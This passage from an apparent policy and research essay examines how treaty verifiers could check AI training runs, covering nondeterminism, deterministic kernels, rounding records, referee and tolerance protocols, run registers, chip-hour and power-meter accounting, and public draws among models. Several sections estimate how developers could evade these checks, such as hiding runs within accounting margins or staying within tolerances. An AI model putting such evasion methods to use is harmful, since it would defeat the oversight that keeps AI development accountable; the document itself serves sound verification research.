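The record includes random seeds as ordinary data or as part of the training state, and nothing restricts how the developer picks them. The batches have to match the commitments, whatever order they come in. Liu and Sharma also make no claims about the starting weights, because they want the system to work for fine-tuning. They assume that a developer can't hide an unlimited amount of information in those weights, since the verifier has them and can inspect them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a reason for caution, as they show that for some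 simple models inspection can't reveal a backdoor in the random numbers.

The nonce doesn't currently fill this gap, because it influences only which updates the system replays. A developer could train privately with a hundred seeds, choose the best and then register a single official attempt with that seed. It would be better to compute the training seed from the nonce after the developer has committed to everything else. The private runs would then reveal nothing about the official one, which would have its own seed. The developer could still repeat the official run privately with the assigned seed, and in pretraining the results might differ enough for the developer to choose among them.

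## Does fixing the seed and the order fix the run?

Two runs of a recipe can produce different models even with the same seed, data order and code. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on hardware and software details that recipes normally leave out. Engineers call differences between such runs *nondeterminism*.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of leading digits. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven. The sum of three numbers can therefore depend on which two the computer adds first, as an example from Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, shows:

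- $(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8 = 0$
- $(10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}$

On the first line, the sum in brackets would need 15 digits. The computer rounds it to $10^8$, and the small number disappears.

In training, many of these sums add up parts of a gradient. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a large sum among many small units that work at the same time. Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate the words of a text to each other. In its fastest version, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The units finish in a different order each time, so the rounding differs. GPU types also differ in how many units they have and how they divide the work, and spreading a run over more GPUs changes how the numbers are grouped.

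These differences start in the last digits but can grow, because a slightly different gradient gives slightly different weights, and the program computes the next gradient from those weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and data order. The weights drifted further apart as training went on, but in their comparison the final weights were less than 1% as far apart as those of models trained on different data orders. The same-seed pretraining reruns by Chang and colleagues drifted almost as far apart as runs with different seeds, probably because they were much larger and longer than the runs in the GPU comparison, which gave the differences more time to grow.

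A fixed seed doesn't even guarantee the same random numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch produced identical numbers on five GPU types when the program requested up to 40,960 at a time, but at 40,961 one of the five produced different numbers. They solved this by drawing large sets of numbers in smaller groups, so a recipe may have to specify the size of each draw as well as the seed and the generator.

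### What a developer gains from nondeterminism

Nondeterminism lets a developer select among runs even if the seed is fixed, and spot checks don't reveal the selection. A verifier retrains a segment starting from the developer's own checkpoint, so rounding differences have only that segment to grow in. Two runs that end far apart can therefore both pass in every segment.

The verifier also has to decide how close a match must be. If the tolerance is too tight, the verifier will reject honest developers, and if it is too loose, developers can make deliberate changes that look like rounding. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpGuard* that a good value is hard to find because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in one part of a model and a sign of a serious error in another. Their system, which ByteDance uses to find bugs in training, compares two runs bit for bit. When they tested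 it on 20 real bugs without the controls on nondeterminism, it still located ten exactly with a tolerance of 0.00001, and seven with a tolerance of 0.001. Those bugs were accidents, and a change designed to stay within the tolerance would presumably be harder to find.

If runs were identical to the last bit, both problems would go away. A given recipe and seed would have only one correct result, so repeating the run would be pointless and the verifier would need no tolerance.

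### Deterministic kernels

A *kernel* is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU. A deterministic kernel makes the units add their parts in a fixed order, so some have to wait. This can reduce the speed of the gradient computation in FlashAttention-3, widely used software for attention, by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues traced much of the loss to poor scheduling. They rearranged the work so that units seldom needed to add to the same total at once, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA's H800 GPUs. Other operations usually lose little speed, so a whole run slows down less than attention does.

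Training can be deterministic at large scale. In production runs on up to 512 processors, Zhou and colleagues fixed the random numbers, the choice of kernels and the order in which processors combine their results. Google could resume training PaLM, a language model with up to 540 billion parameters, from any checkpoint with identical results. According to Zhou and colleagues, this required tight control of the entire hardware and software stack, and in most organizations a single library upgrade could break determinism.

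A deterministic run is repeatable only on the same setup. If the developer may choose the number of GPUs or the software version, each choice can produce a different model from the same seed. The recipe therefore has to fix the setup before the parties draw the seed, and the verifier needs the same kind of hardware, which may be awkward if rival states use different chips.

An honest developer can also fail an exact match, because some processors occasionally compute wrong results without reporting an error. Zhou and colleagues found 21 such machines, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. An agreement would need a procedure for these cases, such as repeating the disputed segment on other machines before anybody alleges a breach.

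### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues developed a method that gives identical results on different types of GPU:

1. The developer trains at a higher precision than the finished model needs, for instance with 64-bit numbers for a 32-bit model.
2. After each layer's computation, the program rounds the results to the lower precision. This usually removes the differences between GPUs, which are in the last digits.
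3. Sometimes two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary. If one computes 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. When a result is close to a boundary, the developer records whether it rounded up or down.
4. An auditor repeats the training. If one of the auditor's results rounds the other way, the auditor follows the developer's record.
5. Both sides hash their weights at regular intervals. If the hashes differ, a search finds the first interval in which the two runs diverged.

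The method produced identical weights on all three GPU types, both when training a 23-million-parameter image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter language model. The developer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as training without the rounding and records, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The records for the image classifier took up about 96 megabytes per update after compression, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 epochs.

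The records also give the developer some choice, since the auditor will accept either direction for a result close enough to the boundary. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that $n$ such results allow $2^n$ different models. They consider the danger limited because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, and the auditor needed no more than about 25 corrections per update. But over the roughly 78,000 updates of the image classifier's run, that could add up to almost two million choices. Nobody seems to have tested how far a developer could steer a model with them.

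Coarser rounding might remove this choice. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped five more binary digits, the auditor needed no corrections. Rounding more coarsely than that slowed training but didn't reduce accuracy. An agreement could therefore require coarse rounding and forbid the records, but this would work only if mismatches stayed as rare in much larger models.

### Reproducible operators and a referee

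In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) avoid such records by making every type of GPU add in the same order. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum of products. Their RepOps library adds the products within each entry in a fixed order, but a GPU can still compute many entries at once because they don't depend on each other. *RepDL* describes a Microsoft library with a similar approach.

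RepOps works in 32-bit precision, and the published version runs on one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues measured how much it slowed training on four NVIDIA GPUs. Training a one-billion-parameter language model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, now says that its kernels give identical results on different hardware and however the work is divided among processors, but it offers them in a product for running trained models.

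Identical results also make it cheap to settle disputes. In Verde, two parties carry out the same training, and if their models differ, a referee finds out who is wrong:

1. Both parties send the referee hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. Both retrain the segment before that point, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one update.
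3. They compare hashes of every operation in that update and find the first one that differs.
4. The referee checks that operation, recomputing it if necessary.

With 20 checkpoints per round, each party repeats less than 6% of the run, and the referee needs very little compute. The referee always reaches the right result if at least one party is honest. The main burden is the second training run. To do that run under an agreement, the verifier or a neutral organization would need the data, the code and as much compute as the developer used. This is more realistic for post-training than for pretraining.

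### Checking within a measured tolerance

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept that results will differ and measure by how much. Before the real run, someone does a short, honest training run, repeats it on different GPUs and records how far the gradients differ. Su and colleagues multiply these differences by three to get the tolerance. They keep a profile of the differences, from smallest to largest, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights.

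The developer then trains and commits to its checkpoints. After that, a random draw picks the segments that a committee retrains. The committee computes gradients at its own endpoint and at the developer's, using the same batch, and rejects the segment if the gradients differ by more than the profile allows.

Su and colleagues tested this on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. Their largest model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion parameters, but they estimated the added computation for fine-tuning only about 25 million of them. With five committee members each retraining 5% of the run, in segments of 2,000 updates, training with verification took 14.3% more computation than training without it. A tolerance measured on one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments when reused on another.

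They also tested an attacker who knew the tolerance and kept every change within it. For Qwen3-4B and segments of 2,000 updates, all the attacks succeeded against an older check that measures the total distance between two sets of weights, but none succeeded against OVIG. This doesn't prove that a different attack would fail.

OVIG does not protect against run selection, because it counts every honest run on supported hardware as compliant. The random checks also miss most isolated changes, since they cover only a small part of the run. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that a cheater would lose, but the deposit in their example is about $490, which would hardly deter a state.

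| Method | Identical bits? | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic attention | Yes, on the same setup | Attention operation only | Up to 37.9% less speed in computing attention gradients |
| Rounding records | Yes, on three NVIDIA GPU types | 117 million parameters | 20–40% more time for the developer, plus storage |
| RepOps | Yes, across NVIDIA GPUs, using one GPU at a time | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 126% more time for that model |
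| OVIG | No | 4 billion parameters, with 25 million trained | 14.3% more computation |

No one has published a test of any of these methods on a run as large as a leading model's pretraining, although PaLM shows that identical results are possible at large scale.

### Planned data sequences

Even if a run were repeatable bit for bit, the developer would still make any choice that the recipe left open. Some of these choices can't come from a seed, because honest developers make them deliberately, as when they save selected data for midtraining.

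A rule that required one random shuffle of all the data would prevent this, but it is uncertain how much it would hinder an honest developer. LeDoux cites research from 2022 in which carefully calculated data orders made training converge faster than random shuffling, on both images and text. LeDoux also cites thousands of experiments from 2021 in which training on easy examples before difficult ones brought only marginal benefits on clean data, though those experiments still shuffled the examples within each stage.

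A better rule would let the developer plan the stages but leave the order within each stage to a randomly drawn seed. Before the parties draw the seed, the developer would have to list the stages, the share of each data source in each stage, and the learning rates. The refusal examples in safety training could have their own rule, such as an equal share in every tenth of the stage, so that the developer couldn't put them all at the beginning.

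This would leave the developer far less choice than a free order. If a plan has five stages and four data sources, with shares set in steps of 5%, each stage has 1,771 possible mixtures and the whole plan allows about 54 bits of choice. Ordering 50,000 examples freely allows about 700,000 bits. But the developer could still test different plans privately on smaller models, so the other side should review the plan before agreeing to it.

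An honest developer would have to settle its data mixture in advance. If the half-trained model turned out to be bad at programming, for example, the developer couldn't add more code. The agreement could allow amendments if the developer registered them and the parties drew a new seed for the remaining stages. Some ordering methods use the model's own gradients to determine which data comes next. A recipe could include such a method, but the verifier would need identical gradients to check the order.

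### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Even if the random numbers used to choose each word come from the agreed seed, tiny rounding differences can change the answers.

Suppose the model gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the program chooses "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that value. If the random number is 0.5999999, a tiny change in the probability can lead the program to choose a different word. The rest of the answer may then differ, and so may its score and the next update.

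Developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two can calculate different probabilities from the same weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) showed that small mismatches of this kind can by themselves cause training to collapse, so honest developers have their own reasons to remove them. For vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers checked every kernel that the two programs used to calculate probabilities and made sure they matched bit for bit.

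*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) achieved such a match for the operations it covers on a 35-billion-parameter model, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The system lists every choice that can affect rounding, such as the kernel, the number format and the order of addition. It hashes the list and checks that both programs use the same version. Over 50 updates, the match made each update take 25% longer on average and did not meaningfully improve the model's scores. The list covers the calculation of probabilities, so a fully repeatable run would also need deterministic kernels for the gradients. An agreed recipe could contain a similar list, and the developer would have to commit to it before the draw.

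Timing is another source of variation. To save time, many systems generate new answers while training continues, so the weights that produce an answer depend on how fast each program runs. A rule could require the developer to generate every batch with the weights from a specified earlier update. In the simplest version, the developer generates all the answers, then trains on them, then starts the next batch. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* points out that training then can't start until the last answer in the batch is complete, so one long answer can leave expensive processors idle.

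A fixed delay would waste less time. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* describes a setting for the queue between generation and training. At the lowest value of this setting, the answers stay about one update behind. But a verifier would need the exact delay, not just a limit. The recipe would also have to fix the version of any model that scores the answers. If the answers depend on live web searches or other outside tools, the developer would have to save what those tools returned, because the verifier might not get the same results later.

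### Restarts and skipped batches

Long training runs rarely go entirely as planned. Google reported in 2022 that its largest PaLM model had about 20 sudden jumps in loss during training. Each time, engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 updates before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches. Training on the same batches from an earlier checkpoint caused no jump, so the data alone were not the cause.

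Decisions like these let a developer do run selection with less compute. It can try several ways of continuing from a checkpoint, compare the results and keep the best, without repeating the whole run. If engineers had two acceptable options at each of 20 restarts, they could arrive at more than a million different models.

The recipe could instead prescribe an automatic response. For example, if the loss stays at least 10% above its recent average for 20 updates in a row, the program returns to the last checkpoint at least 100 updates before the rise and skips the next 300 batches. It then puts the skipped examples back at later positions derived from the seed. These numbers are illustrations, and a developer would have to choose the real ones from experience with earlier runs. An honest developer would be worse off under the rule when it skipped data unnecessarily, or when a different response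 would have rescued the run sooner.

Automatic rules can't deal with every fault. Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance run on a thousand GPUs in which an alarm about unusual gradients went off after more than 3,000 updates. Engineers spent five days changing settings and kernels without finding the cause, which turned out to be a timing error in one kernel that occasionally corrupted a few numbers. Under an agreement, a developer would need permission to repair such a fault. The developer could register the repair, return to the last checkpoint before the fault and continue with the original seed and data order. It would lose some time to paperwork and would have to repeat any training after that checkpoint.

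A restart after an ordinary machine failure shouldn't change the model. The developer has to save the state of the random number generators, the position in the data and the internal state of the training algorithm along with the weights. If the software is deterministic, any updates that the developer repeats must then match the originals exactly, so it would gain nothing by falsely reporting a failure. But mistakes are easy to make. In another case that Zhou and colleagues describe, resumed training diverged because the program had overwritten a single counter, and engineers took three days to find the error.

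### Which checkpoint counts as the finished model?

A developer can also choose among the checkpoints of a single run. For the small network that Ganesh and colleagues studied, this worked as well as choosing among separate runs. By the best-of-N formula, choosing the best of 50 yields a gain of about 2.2 standard deviations. The gain should be much smaller if the learning rate falls close to zero, because the last checkpoints then hardly differ.

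The simplest rule is to fix the number of updates in advance and require the developer to submit the final weights. An honest developer would then bear the risk of training for too long. In some of Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning runs, misalignment became detectable only partway through, so a strict rule could require the developer to submit a final model that is less safe than an earlier checkpoint.

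The recipe could allow for this by naming a few checkpoints and a safety test in advance. The developer would submit the latest of those checkpoints that passed. Because a model's answers vary, the developer could otherwise repeat the test until this rule selected the checkpoint it preferred. To prevent that, the developer would have to run the test only once per checkpoint, with random numbers derived from the agreed seed. The developer would also have to run a handful of extra tests, store the named checkpoints, and accept an earlier, less capable model if the later ones failed.

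## How can unreported runs be exposed or made useless?

Rules on seeds and checkpoints limit the developer's choices within a run, but the verifier can't learn from them how many runs there were. The verifier can try to count the runs, or it can train some models itself and check whether the submitted one looks unusual compared with them. The agreement can also use a public draw to decide which of several models the developer releases, so that the developer gains little by training more.

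### A register of runs

The developer would enter each run in a register before starting it, listing the recipe, the chips and the expected amount of computing. When the run ended, the developer would add the outcome and a fingerprint of the final weights, even if it had abandoned the run halfway. If the register showed 20 runs and the developer submitted one model, the verifier would know that the model could be the best of 20 and could ask to test the other 19.

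A similar system already exists for research papers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a program that observes experiments and has its records signed by a service outside the researchers' control. It records every run it observes, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final report shows how many runs took place and how many the researchers kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that researchers can still do runs without the program.

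A register for AI training would need a definition of a run. If only exact repetitions counted, a developer could change one training example and call the result an experiment. Registering all training above a certain amount of computing would be safer.

A developer might also register one run, repeat it in secret and submit the best result as the registered one. Deadlines would make this harder. If the seed didn't exist until the registered start, the developer couldn't start any of these runs early. If the developer also had to commit to a checkpoint every few hours, it would have to pick one of its parallel runs at the first deadline, before it knew how the models would turn out. It could still continue from that checkpoint in several ways and choose among them at the next deadline, unless the run was repeatable bit for bit.

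### Accounting for chip time

To find runs that the developer never registered, the verifier has to compare the register with what the chips actually did. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme for this in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory to their owners, so the verifier knows which chips a developer has.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software copies the model weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy.
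3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the weights and a training transcript that leads to them.

A hidden run would then show up as weights that match no registered run. Shavit estimated that finding a run of $10^{25}$ operations among ten million chips worldwide, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end, would take 232 inspectors and about 232,000 inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

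Later proposals rely less on the developer's own chips. Baker and colleagues describe one in which secure computers re-run samples of the declared work while sensors, such as power meters, estimate the total amount of computing. If the declared work seems needlessly slow or uses too much power, the chips may also be doing undeclared work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, and the developer has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

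*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the developer can later match the traffic to declared work. It doesn't address undeclared data centres, which a verifier would have to find by tracking chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying treaties still need research or are speculative.

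### Why short runs are easier to hide

Chang and colleagues used about 745 H200-hours to pretrain a billion-parameter model and about 30 to post-train it, a ratio of 25 to 1. (An H200-hour is one hour on one H200 processor.) Suppose a developer with a much larger model has the same ratio and owns 10,000 chips, which provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Pretraining takes 20 million chip-hours and post-training takes 0.8 million. The table shows how many complete runs the developer could hide in a year, given various margins of error in the verifier's accounts.

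| Computing that the verifier can't account for | Chip-hours | Hidden pretraining runs | Hidden post-training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 million | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 4.4 million | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 21.9 million | 1 | 27 |

With a 5% margin, the developer could choose among six post-trained models, five hidden and one declared. That choice would shift the average non-refusal rate by about 2.7 percentage points, based on the best-of-N formula and Chang and colleagues' figures. If the agreement covered only a safety stage that used a tenth of the post-training compute, the developer could hide 54 repeats of that stage within the same margin. Post-training is harder to hide when it takes about as much computing as pretraining, as it may for some of the newest models.

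Shavit's random copies could find smaller runs than such accounts can. If a hidden run uses $D$ chip-days, each chip makes $f$ copies a day and inspectors check a share $q$ of the chips, the probability of finding at least one copy is roughly

$$P = 1 - e^{-fDq}$$

With $f = 0.1$, inspectors would have to check one of the 10,000 chips to have a 90% chance of finding the hidden pretraining run, and seven for the hidden post-training run. But for a 12-hour fine-tuning run on 64 chips, they would have to check about 7,200. Shavit's scheme doesn't cover runs that small, and a developer could do them on chips that nobody tracks.

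### What can a power meter rule out?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that copying weights requires monitoring software the developer can't tamper with, which doesn't yet exist. They studied how much hidden computing a verifier could rule out with a power meter, which can sit outside the developer's machines.

The difficulty is that the energy needed for a calculation varies. On an A100 processor, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the numbers involved. The verifier has to allow for the expensive case. A developer that arranges the cheap case saves up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation, and a hidden 8-bit operation can cost as little as 0.51. With these measurements, the limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity for 16-bit operations, is

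$$\min\big(2.14h + 0.26,\; 2(1-h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first expression is the energy limit. Its slope is 1.09 divided by 0.51, and the 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the machine draws apart from the computing itself. The second expression is the limit set by free time on the machine, doubled because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The two limits meet at $h = 0.42$, where the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the machine's capacity.

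This worst case may be unattainable, but Kimpson and colleagues built a run that hid work worth 0.41 of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. Re-running the declared work would lower the limit to 0.34 if the verifier also knew the chips' clock speed, which no method now in use can establish. In the most favourable case, which assumes the hidden work resembles certain language-model calculations, the limit was 0.059. For hidden training in 16-bit numbers, the most likely format for a leading model, the limit was 0.66 with the meter and a check on the declared number format, and 0.23 with re-running. The 25% row in the budget is therefore more realistic than the 1% row.

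Long runs also give a detector more time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect the regular rhythm of training hidden among declared work for users. The paper's test catches most disguised runs within a day. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, pretraining took about four days on eight processors, while post-training took less than four hours.

A secret repeat of a declared run is harder to recognize than other hidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check that compares a processor's electric current with recordings of declared work and raises an alarm if they don't match. A repeat would presumably match because it is the same work, so the verifier would have to notice that the work had been done twice.

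Whistleblowers could help expose unreported runs, since months of unregistered pretraining would be hard to hide from staff. But Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes would be reliable for small-scale use of AI, which needs few people, and the same applies to a short post-training run.

### Comparison with fresh runs

A verifier doesn't have to find the hidden runs if it can show that the submitted model is suspiciously unusual. It trains $k$ new models with the agreed recipe and measures the same property in all of them, such as how often they refuse harmful requests. If the developer didn't select its model, each of the $k+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest value. An honest submission therefore comes first with probability

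$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is 5% for $k = 19$. A developer that submits the highest of $N$ runs comes first whenever the highest of all $N+k$ models is one of its own, so the probability is

$$\frac{N}{N+k}$$

For 100 runs and 19 fresh models, this is 84%. The test works whether or not the values follow a bell curve.

Using more fresh models improves the test if the verifier adjusts the threshold. With 99 fresh models, the verifier can treat a developer's model as suspicious if it ranks in the top five, and this still flags only 5% of honest developers.

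| Runs the developer chooses from | Submission beats all 19 fresh models | Submission is in the top five with 99 fresh models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 34% | 39% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A high rank is a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove selection. If one developer in a hundred submitted the best of 100 runs and the others were honest, only about 15% of the models that ranked first out of 20 would have been selected this way.

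The calculation assumes that the fresh runs differ from an honest developer's run only by chance, so the verifier has to use the same data, code and settings, and collect the same number of test answers from each model. Different hardware could also matter, though in Chang and colleagues' same-seed pretraining reruns it lowered the correlation between models by only 0.011, and the margin of error included zero.

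The compute required may be acceptable for post-training. At Chang and colleagues' rates, 19 runs would take about 570 H200-hours, less than a single pretraining run. If the fresh models also had to be pretrained, the total would be about 14,700 H200-hours.

The main weakness is that the verifier must know which property to measure. A developer might select its model for its response to one of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts that Chang and colleagues used. A verifier with 19 fresh models could test all the prompts, but barring ties, even an honest submission would rank first among the 20 models on about 160 of them, so the prompt the developer selected for would not stand out.

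Testing fewer properties helps, but each one still adds a chance of a false alarm. To test ten properties and keep the overall risk at 5%, the verifier could train 199 fresh models and react only if the submitted model ranks first among all 200 on some property. The best of 100 hidden runs would then rank first on the relevant property only 33% of the time. The verifier should therefore choose a short list of properties before it sees the submission, and keep the list secret from the developer until the model is submitted. Shavit notes that nuclear inspectors also keep some of their methods secret.

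A developer that expects the test can submit a less extreme model. A model that exceeds 90% of runs has only a 14% chance of beating all 19 fresh models. By Chang and colleagues' figures, submitting it would still shift the average non-refusal rate by about 2.7 points.

### Letting a public draw choose

An agreement can also remove most of the benefit of having several models. It can require the developer to train a fixed number of registered models and commit to all of them before a public source of random numbers determines which one the developer may release. Alternatively, it can require all the models to pass a safety test before the developer may release any.

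Suppose that 5% of runs produce a certain type of model, for example one that gives way to a particular jailbreak.

| Outcome | 1 model | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can choose this type | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| A public draw picks this type | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All models pass a test that always detects this type | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The draw keeps the developer's chance of getting the type of model it wants at 5%, however many models it registers. Allowing only one registered run would do the same with less compute, but registering several lets the verifier see how much the recipe's results vary and makes hidden runs less useful. The developer needs 20 attempts on average to get one model of the type it wants, and 200 to fill all ten places in a draw. With 100 attempts, it could expect to fill about five places, for a 50% chance in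 the draw. If it could choose from those 100 runs itself, its chance would be over 99%.

As with a seed, the developer must not be able to repeat the draw until it likes the result, since three rounds would raise its chance of getting such a result from 5% to 14%. Withdrawn models therefore have to stay in the register, and the agreement has to limit the number of rounds.

Requiring every model to pass works best as a test of the recipe. If the recipe produces a dangerous model 5% of the time, testing ten models has a 40% chance of revealing this. However, the rule works only for dangers that the test can detect. If the developer may choose among the models that passed, it can still select for anything the test missed, so the final choice should also be random.

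Nobody seems to have published a trial of the draw or the comparison test with language models.

### How well does pre-registration work?

A developer can train many models and submit one, much as researchers can make a drug look better by measuring many outcomes and reporting the best. Sponsors of US drug trials have to register their statistical analyses in advance, and Chou and colleagues cite this as a precedent for registering a search among models.

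US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results to a public register within a year of completion, but many sponsors have not complied. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had met the deadline for 41% of them and had reported results at some point for 64%. The register at least made the missing results visible. A short training run would be easier to hide than an unregistered trial, because it needs only chips and a few engineers, while a trial needs patients and hospitals.

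*TypedCSIP* (2026), a machine learning study of conflicts between Chinese laws, registered 18 main seeds, 12 backup seeds, the training code and the decision rule before taking any measurements. A short program computed the seeds from the hash of an earlier registration, so the researchers couldn't change them after seeing the results. But anyone could compute the seeds once that earlier registration existed, so a dishonest developer could still try them privately before registering them.

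Even honest researchers can break their own plans. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) registered 60 runs, and the researchers planned not to look at any results until all had finished. But their software evaluated each model as soon as it was ready, so they had seen results before they corrected an error in the registered files and reached their verdict. They disclosed this and reported that they had not changed the scientific plan based on the results. A register for an AI agreement would need software that withheld results automatically, because a promise not to look is hard to check.

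Keita and Homan point out that pre-registration commits researchers to a plan but doesn't prove that the reported numbers came from it. A training transcript can provide that proof for a registered run. Chou and colleagues also see a difficulty because companies constantly update their models and may even change the goals. An agreement could treat each update as a new registered run, though a developer that released updates every week would have to register many runs.

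### Objections from developers

Developers can object that these rules require too much computing. At Chang and colleagues' rates, post-training ten models instead of one would raise the total computing for a model by about 35%. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and that in arms control, demanding the strictest checks may have made countries less likely to comply. An agreement could therefore limit the draw to a short final stage and require comparison runs for only a random sample of models. The extra models would also give an honest developer better evidence of how safe the recipe is.

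Secrecy is a harder problem, because a rival can infer how well a project is going from the number and timing of its runs. The register could, however, hold fingerprints and be open only to the verifier. Fresh runs are more intrusive, because the verifier needs the whole recipe, including the data. Shavit suggests checking sensitive material on a trusted computing cluster, as do Baker and colleagues. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the developer would control what information left the building, perhaps only a pass or fail result.

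Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features built into chips. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could defeat the current versions of these features. Nineteen full training runs would also expose a developer's secrets for much longer than a spot check would.

Finally, a random draw can force a developer to release a worse model than its best. With ten models, the developer gives up an average of 1.5 standard deviations on whatever score it cares about. A compromise would be to rank the ten models on a test agreed in advance and draw at random from the top five. On average, the developer would keep about half the benefit of choosing the best. If a hidden property occurs in 5% of runs and has nothing to do with the test, the chance of releasing a model with it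 would stay at 5%. Even if every model with that property scored well on the test, the chance could not exceed 10%.
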